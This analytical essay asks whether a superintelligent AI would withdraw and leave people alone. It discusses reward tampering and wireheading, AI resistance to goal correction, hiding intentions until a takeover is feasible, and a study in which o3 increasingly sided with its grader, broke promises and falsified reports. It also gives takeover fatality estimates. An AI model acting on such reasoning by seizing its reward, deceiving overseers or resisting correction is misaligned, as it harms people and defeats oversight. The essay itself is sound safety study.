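Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI would ever be satisfied enough to leave people alone. They agree that some wants can be satisfied. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land hoards oxygen. They give three reasons for their doubt in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. First, an AI is likely to have many goals, and if even one is insatiable, the AI will want the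 rest of the universe for it. Second, it may never be certain that it has achieved a goal, and it can always use more resources to become slightly surer. Third, it may want to keep something safe until the end of time, and it can always build more defences, for example against aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

They apply this even to an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could keep checking the colour and fortify the car to stop anyone from painting it blue. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar on a small scale, because they weren't sure the scorer would accept the flags they already had.

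### How much is enough?

A worked example helps to show how strong these objections are. Suppose the AI's chance of getting its red car depends on how many units of resources, *R*, it uses:

*P*(*R*) = 1 − e⁻ᴿ

One unit of resources gives the AI a 63% chance of success, and five units give it 99.3%. If success is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and using resources doesn't lower its utility, then every extra unit raises its expected utility. Even the twentieth unit adds a little, less than four billionths, so the AI wants every unit it can get.

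Now suppose the AI slightly dislikes using resources, and loses a millionth of a point of utility for each unit:

*U*(*R*) = 1 − e⁻ᴿ − 0.000001 × *R*

A little more of *R* gains the AI e⁻ᴿ per unit and loses it 0.000001 per unit. The gain and loss are equal when *R* = ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 units, and the AI stops there. It still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but it would lose more than it gained by reducing that chance further.

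A very weak dislike is therefore enough to answer the objection about certainty. Even if the dislike were a million times weaker, the AI would stop at 27.6 units. The objection about defence is not much stronger in this example. Suppose the car has to stay red for ten billion years, and the chance that someone repaints it in any year is e⁻ᴿ. The AI then stops at about ln(10¹⁰ × 10⁶), or 36.8 units.

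Having many goals is a more serious problem. If the AI also wants as many paperclips as possible, and the paperclips it can make from one unit are worth two millionths of a point to it, the dislike is too weak and the AI takes everything. The dislike has to outweigh all the AI's insatiable goals combined, and nobody could be confident that it does without knowing every goal.

The formula also lowers the amount at which the AI would stop, because it makes the chance of failure fall very quickly. If that chance were 1/(1 + *R*) instead, the AI would stop at 999 units. If its defences had to outmatch an opponent who kept building too, no fixed amount would be enough.

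Even an AI that stops early has to get its 13.8 units from somewhere. It dislikes using resources, whoever owns them, so it has no reason to prefer an asteroid to a power station in Ohio. If reaching the asteroid takes extra fuel, it will prefer the power station. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems. It would start on Earth, and the simplest way to get those solar systems might be to use up Earth first. It might also see people as competitors, or fear that they would build a rival superintelligence. Having enough brings *L* to zero only if the AI can meet its needs elsewhere just as easily and has nothing to fear from the people it leaves alone.

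### Lazy agents with hard-working servants

An AI that satisfices accepts any plan that is good enough. Some people hope for such an AI, but it has no reason to choose a smaller plan over a larger one when both are good enough. For example, if a 99% chance of a red car is good enough, 4.6 units of resources are enough, but seizing the whole planet also gives at least a 99% chance. An AI that dislikes using resources has a reason to choose the smaller plan, so it is safer.

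Yudkowsky and Soares raise a further objection in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. Even a very lazy person, who sounds harmless, might well create a servant to do all his work for ever if he saw a way to do it.

In the example, suppose the AI dislikes only its own use of resources. Working alone, it stops at 13.8 units, with a utility of about 0.999985. If it can instead use one unit to build a second AI that has no such dislike and is practically certain to succeed, its utility is 0.999999. It therefore builds the second AI, which turns the planet into defences for a car.

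The obvious fix is to make the AI count everything used by the machines it sets in motion. A servant that used a million units would then lower the AI's score by a whole point, as much as the car raises it, so the AI would not build the servant. But someone has to decide what counts. If the AI sells a design to a company that then builds a thousand factories, it is unclear whether those factories should count against the AI.

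It also matters whether the AI dislikes effort or resource use. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that as people become cleverer and better equipped, they get more done with the same effort. They like to ask people who claim to have no great ambitions whether they would let a friendly genie wipe out malaria. A dislike of effort would therefore protect people less as an AI grew more capable, since taking apart a planet might eventually take little effort. A dislike of resource use works the other way. If better technology made each unit ten times as effective, the AI in the example would stop at 1.6 units.

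A trait is reflectively stable if it survives when the agent can inspect and rewrite itself or build successors. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that laziness is reflectively stable. Developers could penalise an AI in training for trying too hard, though they expect companies not to bother because lazy AI is less profitable. They predict that such training would produce a superficial fix that would fail by the time the AI was clever enough to cure cancer. In their view, "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too hard, and don't build anything else that pushes harder".

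This is a prediction, offered without an experiment to test it, and in some cases there is reason to expect the opposite. An AI whose final goals include a dislike of using resources would not want to build a successor without that dislike, because such a successor would be a disaster by the AI's own standards. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals applies to modest goals as much as to grand ones. But an AI that merely has a habit of not trying hard does not value the habit, and may drop it on noticing that it gets in the way. Whether restraint lasts may therefore depend on whether training can make the AI want it, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

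### Rewriting the goal

An AI that can rewrite itself might not need to start with a modest goal, because it could give itself one. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued this in *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025). Economists usually assume local nonsatiation, which means that however much people have, some small change would make them better off. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, Smith argues that this assumption fails for an agent that can re-engineer itself to reach a "bliss point", where no change would make it better off. Such an agent, he says, would have no use for infinite water, energy or land. He suggests deliberately giving fairly clever AIs the ability to change their own utility functions, so that each could become a "harmless stoner".

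Smith thinks people are already moving in this direction, because richer societies consume more services and their consumption of goods has levelled off. That is some evidence that people's desire for goods can be satisfied, but it happened without anyone rewriting their desires. Services can also need a lot of physical resources, such as those that run on data centres.

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, had reached the stronger conclusion that every superintelligence people design would end up inert. He considers a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle, scoring 100 for putting the tiles in order and losing a point for each step. If the program can change its scoring rule, it can set its score to infinity however the tiles are arranged. No score is higher, so it never moves another tile. Menezes argues that designers can't prevent this in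 a superintelligence, because by definition it can find a way around any protection they think of.

Menezes allows for exceptions. An AI produced by something like natural selection would in effect have survival as its goal, and would be dangerous. A designed AI might start such a process before it learned how to rewrite itself. An AI would also be dangerous during the stage when it is more capable than people but can't yet break the protection around its utility function. He concludes that better protection makes an AI more dangerous, because it prolongs that stage.

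The trouble with the puzzle is that the program judges the rewrite by the new rule. By the old rule, rewriting takes a step and leaves the tiles out of order, so it scores −1, far worse than 98. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what difference this makes. In their model, an agent adds up its utility over time and gives later steps less weight:

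value = *u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + …

Every *u* lies between 0 and 1, as does *γ*. In the paper's terms, a hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time. A realistic agent scores every step with the function it has now and foresees how a rewrite would change its later behaviour.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in the text interface where it enters its moves. The bug lets it type a command that fixes its utility at 1 for ever. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, so that a constant utility of 1 adds up to 10. If the agent plays well, it expects a utility of 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. If it types the command, it will stop caring about its moves and get only 0.1 per step by its original standard, or 1 in total. A hedonistic agent compares 10 with 6 and types the command, while a realistic agent compares 1 with 6 and keeps playing chess.

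Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent, even if it can change itself in any way at any time, will only turn into versions that serve its original goal just as well. They also described an ignorant agent, which doesn't foresee how changing itself would affect its later actions and might do so by accident.

The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what each change to itself would do. It counts against Smith's proposal if the AI is realistic, since such an AI could make itself content but would decline to. A realistic AI would also resist later attempts to correct its goal. But the theorem does not refute Smith or Menezes in every case. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise whatever utility they register at each step, as in reinforcement learning, do have an incentive to rewrite themselves.

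A hedonistic agent might not be harmless after it changes its scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues mention that it could stop caring whether anyone shuts it down, which would be benign, or could care only about surviving to enjoy its high score, which would be bad. Menezes's program is inert because its new rule gives everything the same score, so it has nothing to defend. But an agent that plans ahead might predict, before making the change, that people would want their chess player back and restore the old rule. It would then have a reason to stop them first.

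### A fortress around the camera

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the information that goes into it. If the chess agent's goal is to receive reward, it can keep that goal and hack the program that sends the reward. This is wireheading, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards may well take control of those rewards. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the idea with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and tries to make it as high as possible. Its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera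 saw, so it can't tell which one it is supposed to raise. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, and from then on it works to control what the camera sees.

Such an agent would compete with people for energy rather than withdraw, even though it needs only a camera, a piece of paper with a 1 on it and a little electricity. Its goal is for the camera to see a 1 forever, and asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans could damage the camera. More energy can always reduce these risks slightly, so the agent would try to use every joule on Earth to build a fortress around its camera.

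As with the red car, the agent can always become a little more certain of success, even though its reward can't go above 1. Here too, a slight dislike of using resources would limit the fortress, but an agent that has learned to value only reward won't have that dislike. The argument also depends on the agent planning far ahead, since an agent that cared only about the next hour would have little use for a fortress. Cohen and colleagues discuss limiting how far ahead an agent plans and several other remedies, including training AI to imitate people, but they have concerns about all of them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

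People would probably try to stop an AI they caught tampering with its reward. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI would therefore have to hide its intention until it had a workable plan for taking over. Until then, it would look content with its work.

Moving into space might not solve the problem. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats control of the reward as a source of conflict separate from the need for physical resources, and notes that building industry away from Earth tends to require more autonomy and looser supervision. An AI there could more easily take control of its own reward. It could then keep its camera inside an asteroid, far from anyone who might interfere. This would lower *L*, but the AI would still be a little safer if nobody on Earth could send a ship after it.

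### Do models already care about their graders?

All of this assumes that training can make an AI want reward itself, rather than whatever people meant to reward. These goals are hard to tell apart. As long as the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewards what the developers want, a model that wants high scores behaves just like one that wants to please the developers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the other set, the preferences were reversed.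 Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured:

grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them)

The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both parties and 100 percentage points for one that always sided with the grader. The experiment had to set the grader against somebody else because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them. The researchers put the preferences into training instead of the prompt because models often suspect that a preference stated in a prompt is a test.

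They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and averaged the results over 14 kinds of programming task. The model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

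The same thing happened when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
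|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty accounted for most of the difference. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks. The average grader gap on a choice of coding style was 86 points for a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. It was 15 points for a model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

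The rising trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in some other model might only mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. More importantly here, Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal. A high score might fully satisfy the first kind of model, but the second would go on pursuing its other goal, which might be insatiable.

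### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

If some AIs want high scores for their own sake, developers could give them high scores. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposed this in 2026 and compared such wants to hunger. Hunger is not dangerous in itself, but nearly everyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without stealing.

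To find out what the AI would accept, the developers offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward, such as a particular score, and a gamble. The gamble has a 99% chance of giving the AI whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide, and a 1% chance of a neutral result. They adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. From then on, they give it that reward for every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and they may add a small bonus for good work. Even an AI that wants its rewards to count in training could be easy to satisfy, if it doesn't mind the developers applying them to a copy that nobody uses.

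If cheap wants are all that set the AI against its developers, it should try to take over only when:

chance of success > 0.99 × chance that the developers keep their promise

An AI that was 90% sure its developers would pay it would need a better than 89% chance of success to make rebellion worthwhile. An AI whose wants were unmet might rebel at much worse odds, because it has little to lose. In the test, the payments lower *L* because the AI has less to gain from a takeover, and the risk of losing them adds to *G*.

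The author admits that the proposal has serious limits, including that it is hard to find out what an AI wants. When the author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, it reluctantly chose the donation in one attempt and refused to choose in the other. Both times it denied having hidden preferences. The denials might be true, or the model might have thought that admitting to such preferences would look bad. An AI may also doubt that its developers will deliver what they promised, particularly once they no longer need its trust.

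Meeting an AI's easily satisfied desires could even make things worse. Suppose 90% of an AI's motivation is a desire for high scores, and the other 10% is a desire for power over the long run. Once it is sure of its scores, the desire for power would guide nearly all of its choices, although it would still be more afraid of getting caught than an AI that wanted only power. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's point about many goals, and satisfying some of the goals doesn't answer it.

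A satisfied AI might also become lazy. If wanting high scores kept it working after its code had failed ten times, it might give up sooner once it had enough. The author thinks a little more training could probably fix this, but that training might also make the AI harder to satisfy, much as people get used to a pay rise.

The author recommends the idea mainly for AIs that can't yet overpower their developers, and calls it "not an indefinitely scalable solution". A superintelligence would not need people to give it high scores, because it could set its own score to the maximum. People would then matter to it mainly because they might change the score back.

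## Would slight concern for people protect them, and what would it leave them?

An AI that cares about people even a little has a reason to leave them alone even if they can't threaten it or offer it anything. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argued that an AI would give up so little by sparing people that even a tiny preference about them, for or against, would decide whether it did.

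Christiano compares the resources an AI would need to protect people with what humans would spend on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies would willingly spend far more than that to help aliens, treat fictional characters well or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an advanced AI to have a similarly messy collection of preferences, with many chances for one of them to concern the civilisation that built it. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a little, but not one of 10%.

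Christiano's only example is humans, who evolved without anyone trying to make them kind to weaker creatures. He still estimates that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping such creatures get what they want. Developers train AI on human writing and reward it for treating people well, which seems at least as likely to produce some kindness. Yudkowsky objected that human kindness has particular causes, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that having many separate causes makes kindness look easier to produce, since other minds would probably have some causes of their own.

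He found a different objection more persuasive. Evolution shaped people's motives before they were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer. This continued training would gradually remove kindness only if kindness lowered the AI's scores. Training on tasks like those of the Hugging Face attackers might have this effect, because consideration for outsiders can get in the way of a solution.

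Christiano's reasoning also applies to harmful preferences. In the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the forum version of Yudkowsky's essay (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence), one reader raised the possibility of an AI that slightly enjoys watching its enemies suffer. If sparing people takes few resources, the AI's attitude to them matters more, whether it is kind or cruel.

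### A substitute for humanity

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects a powerful AI to build whatever best satisfies that concern, which probably wouldn't be existing people. He thinks getting an AI to care about people even slightly, and to keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment (getting an AI to want what its makers intend).

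In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares develop this with a comparison to conservation. Even people who love nature might, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could interpret that goal in many ways. It might grant every wish, within an energy budget, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

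Christiano answered that when people try to help someone who clearly hates the help, they usually try something else. Soares was more worried about people who agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would have refused at the start. After the exchange, Soares leaned somewhat more towards thinking that an AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

All of these examples involve an AI that tries to help. A comment on Soares's essay suggests that an AI might instead absorb from human culture a respect for the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would respect the boundaries of those it found. This kind of concern is the most likely to lead an AI to leave people alone. An AI that wants people to flourish has a reason to cure their diseases and settle their wars, and so to become deeply involved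 in their lives, whereas one that only wants to respect their boundaries has a reason to stay away. Nor would a substitute for humanity satisfy it. It would still have to decide whether actions such as mining the Moon or warming Earth by half a degree violate those boundaries.

### How much delay would slight concern buy?

Even the right kind of concern might be too weak. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly about people might give up none of its resources for them.

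A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025) imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use. It would lose eight billion units by killing all eight billion people, so it would give up to eight million stars to avoid doing so. The commenter thought that an AI like this would slow its expansion to spare people.

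That depends on how long the delay is. An AI that starts expanding a year late loses roughly one galaxy, or about 250 billion stars. Eight million stars are therefore worth about 17 minutes. To wait a month, the AI would have to value each person at more than two stars. An AI that was willing to give up a fixed share of everything within reach could be far more patient:

| What the AI would give up to spare people | Longest delay it would accept |
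|---|---|
| Eight million stars | 17 minutes |
| A trillionth of everything it could reach | A day and a half |
| A billionth of everything it could reach | 4 years |

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means being willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, however large that is in absolute terms. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not have this kind of concern, since people just happen to be using some of the matter. But human motives are often different, and he doubts that even people with fairly utilitarian views would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

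The objection therefore holds for a pure maximiser, like the agent in the regions model, while the reply holds if AIs turn out more like people. However, Redwood Research notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have little to do with their main work. An AI like this might be willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people but never do it, though Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

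### Chimpanzees, horses and national parks

Both sides also argue from the way humans treat animals. In an essay that Afflictor quotes, Lyle Cantor points out that chimpanzees are the most intelligent animals apart from humans, but their numbers are falling because people have other uses for the places where they live, not because anyone hates them.

This shows that a lack of ill will offers little protection. In the discussion of *Are We Their Chimps?*, one participant suggested that people neglect chimpanzees because they have limited attention and must choose what to value, while a superintelligence might not. Another replied that people care much more about other things and would happily trade the animals' welfare for them. The size of the sacrifice is probably a more important difference than attention. Leaving a forest standing can cost a farmer a large part of a year's income, but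 leaving Earth alone might mean an AI gives up only a billionth of what it could have. Chimpanzees also didn't build humans or train them to be considerate. On the other hand, people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, while chimpanzees can't build a rival to humanity.

Soares prefers the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses exist because some people like them. So usefulness protects an animal only until something more useful comes along, and affection can last longer. But people had bred most of the earlier horses to work, and bred fewer when they no longer needed them. Humans have children without any AI's help, so they would not die out merely because they were no longer useful. The horses people still keep are a less comforting comparison, since even a much-loved horse has an owner who decides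 where it lives and whether it breeds.

Farm animals fare worse than either, but Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that their treatment is a misleading guide to how an AI would treat people. Farm animals suffer because people want their meat, milk and eggs, whereas an advanced superintelligence would have no use for people and so no such reason to treat them badly. Nesov thinks that an AI might instead treat humanity as people would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't let die out if they could save it safely and with few resources. This is plausible about people, but it is disputed whether an AI would feel the same way.

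Earth makes up about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, and one reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that national parks probably take up at least as large a share of Earth's land. Another replied that the parks' share would be smaller if land were measured by its economic value. To a new AI, Earth would be more like a city centre than a mountain range, because all the AI's factories would be there.

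The other comparison revises Yudkowsky's, which likened sparing Earth's sunlight to a gift of $77 from Bernard Arnault. Suppose instead that you own a company that earns $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and makes it earn $170 billion. You ask to keep getting your $77 a year so that you don't starve. Most people would find this more reasonable than asking for a gift, and humanity would likewise be asking to keep something it already has. But the request would persuade only an AI that already thought people had some claim to Earth.

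### How many people would a takeover kill?

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts it as death if an AI rewires people's minds without their informed consent, or turns their brains into software against their considered wishes. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

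| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes Earth uninhabitable or uses it up | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, probably including the cases of extinction |
| AIs kill people in order to seize or keep power (if industry has not caused extinction) | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

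If there is a 25% chance that everyone dies, and 35% of people die on average otherwise, the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

Slight concern matters mostly for the first cause. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be impatient, or might be competing in an industrial race where any that slowed down would fall behind. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. He then lowers the risk a little because the AIs might care much more than slightly, or might not want rapid industrial growth. A small motive would do little about the other two causes. If killing people made a takeover more likely to succeed, an AI would need a strong reason not to kill them.

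The 85% includes AIs that would spare people only because someone else might reward them for it. Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be kind enough without such a reward at roughly 50%. Using that figure lowers the 70% to 40%, so much of his optimism depends on the prospect of such rewards. The commenter who suggested the numbers about stars accepted the structure of the argument, but put the chance that AIs would care about people for their own sake at 1%, and the chance that AIs would spare people for any reason at no more than 10 to 15%. No existing data could show whose estimates are closer.

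John Clark Levin expects a more divided outcome. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures in which people align the AI or keep it under control. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

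One of his reasons is that people would fight back if they saw the oceans were about to boil, and would either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Another is that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths from a pandemic down until there are too many patients, and an army protects civilians until it loses. He also compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This comparison is weaker than his other reasons because an AI, unlike a falling aeroplane, can choose how many people to kill. Resistance would also matter less to an AI so powerful that people could not hurt it.

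Neither estimate is the chance that an AI would withdraw. In a takeover as Greenblatt defines it, people have already lost control, so the survivors would not be living as before, and might be in shelters on a ruined planet. An AI that left without ever seizing power would not count towards his estimate, but would count towards Levin's 63%.

### Living at an AI's sufferance

It is less clear what people would lose if an AI could rule them but chose not to. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that they would lose their freedom. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which people are free only if nobody dominates them. Pettit defines one agent as dominating another if it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger agent to take account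 of the other's interests.

An AI's power to take away people's freedom matters even if it never uses that power. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but can end that freedom at any time.

Sparrow compares a friendly AI that interferes only for people's own good to a benevolent dictator. Citizens can be free under a government because they can contest what it does and, in the end, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people wouldn't satisfy him, although he admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. People would still be unfree if the AI could harm them whenever it wanted to. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to act against them, and he doubts that anyone could build such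 limits into a superintelligence.

By this standard, people would be unfree even if an AI had left for the asteroids and never troubled them again, as long as it could come back. That seems too strict as a test of whether they are largely unaffected. A small country next to a nuclear power also depends partly on its neighbour's restraint, but it still runs its own schools and courts. Sparrow is more convincing about the practical effects. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence and to find it harder to plan while worrying about how it will react. A government might drop a plan to build ships or a second AI, even if the first AI had never objected to either.

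Distance could reduce this kind of power more reliably than a promise. If an AI had moved all its machines 100 light-years away, it would learn of events on Earth a century late and need at least another century to respond, so it could hardly interfere in the choices of anyone now alive. An AI running in a data centre in Ohio could interfere within a second, even if it had withdrawn into its own thoughts.

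### A small share of the universe

Nesov thinks that permanent disempowerment is a likely outcome if companies soon build AIs that can develop new technology without human help. People would survive and live as well as their resources allowed, because the AIs would care about them slightly and would need few resources to look after them. But the AIs would hold nearly all of the galaxies within reach. Humanity's small share would include too little matter for computing for any human to ever grow into a mind as powerful as the strongest AIs. It would also limit how long humanity could last in the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere.

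One reader called this a fragile balance, because people would die out if the AIs valued them a little less and would have some real power if the AIs valued them a little more. Nesov described a way to preserve humanity using very few resources. A superintelligence could let everyone die and restart the species later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be the first human society. He acknowledged that this would kill the people living now, though he counts it as preserving humanity's future.

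Withdrawal would leave people much more than that, since they would go on running Earth. But if the AI claimed the other stars first, humanity could never have them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online material for If Anyone Builds It that it would be "a cosmic-scale tragedy" for humanity to ruin all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe. They don't insist that humans fill the rest. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, they say they would welcome strange and varied alien civilisations, but they expect a hastily built superintelligence to leave the galaxies empty of anyone who could enjoy them. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they mention that an AI might keep records of people and sell copies to aliens who run them in a zoo, but they take little comfort in that possibility.

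In the comments on Soares's essay, Carl Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they, their loved ones and their society survive than about who controls the cosmos. He thinks that if an AI would probably let people live, it would be deceptive to warn them that it will almost certainly kill them, even to protect a cosmic future that matters more to the person giving the warning. Soares replied that many people claim to care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and those close to them, but he guesses they would change their minds on reflection. He and Yudkowsky acknowledge that most people simply say they don't want superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends.

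Shulman's view fits the ordinary meaning of "largely unaffected" better, since someone who never planned to leave Earth loses nothing noticeable if an AI owns Andromeda. But their distant descendants might be affected, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make Earth too hot for people in about a billion years. They would then have to move, and the AI might already be using every other place they could go.

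## Would an AI that withdrew be followed by others that did not?

An AI that moves to the asteroids leaves behind the people who built it, and they still have the computers and methods to build another. People stay largely unaffected only if every powerful AI leaves them alone. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 90% chance of withdrawing, whatever the others did. The chance that the first ten all withdraw is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that the first fifty do is about 0.5%.

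This calculation assumes that the AIs' choices are independent. If every sufficiently intelligent mind lost interest in people, the fiftieth AI would be as likely to leave as the first. An AI that stayed might also be harmless, since it could be the helpful machine its developers had wanted. But developers would try to change whatever had made the earlier AIs leave, so later ones would probably be less likely to leave.

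### A solar panel in the woods

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He writes that OpenAI would call that a failure and build a new one, and that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would continue. He is answering people who hope that superintelligences will each use a few gigawatts of sunlight and want no more. Some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, he argues, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep working.

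Yudkowsky also expects training to make easygoing AIs rare. OpenAI trained o1, the model that got around the broken security puzzle, by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. Through this training, o1 learned to notice its errors, back up and try something else. Yudkowsky compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that has no emotions but fights for every pawn because doing so is part of how it searches for a win. Someone could write a version that gives away a pawn when it is sure of winning, but that version would be no simpler.

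Commercial pressure also favors AIs that work hard. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies have already retrained models that acted a bit lazy to make them push harder. Harder tasks, such as developing medical cures, require more initiative. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same book, adds that users don't want an AI to be lazy about their requests, and that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one.

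This explains why a company would replace an AI that ignored its work, but not why it would replace one that did its work well and spent 1% of its computing time on a map of Andromeda. Customers might put up with that as long as no rival product was better value. But an AI that kept its job would still be deeply involved in human affairs.

Developers can retrain an AI only while they control it. An AI might work hard for years and leave once nobody could stop it. Its behaviour in training would have given the developers no reason to correct it, and the next AI they built might do the same.

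### Which habits does training spread?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that a reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A model that solves a programming task honestly, only because it expects a grader to catch any cheating, is also seeking reward.

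Variety matters because it reduces the practice a narrow trick gets without reducing the practice a general habit gets. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 rounds of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only two if there are 500. A habit that helps with every kind gets all 1,000 in both cases.

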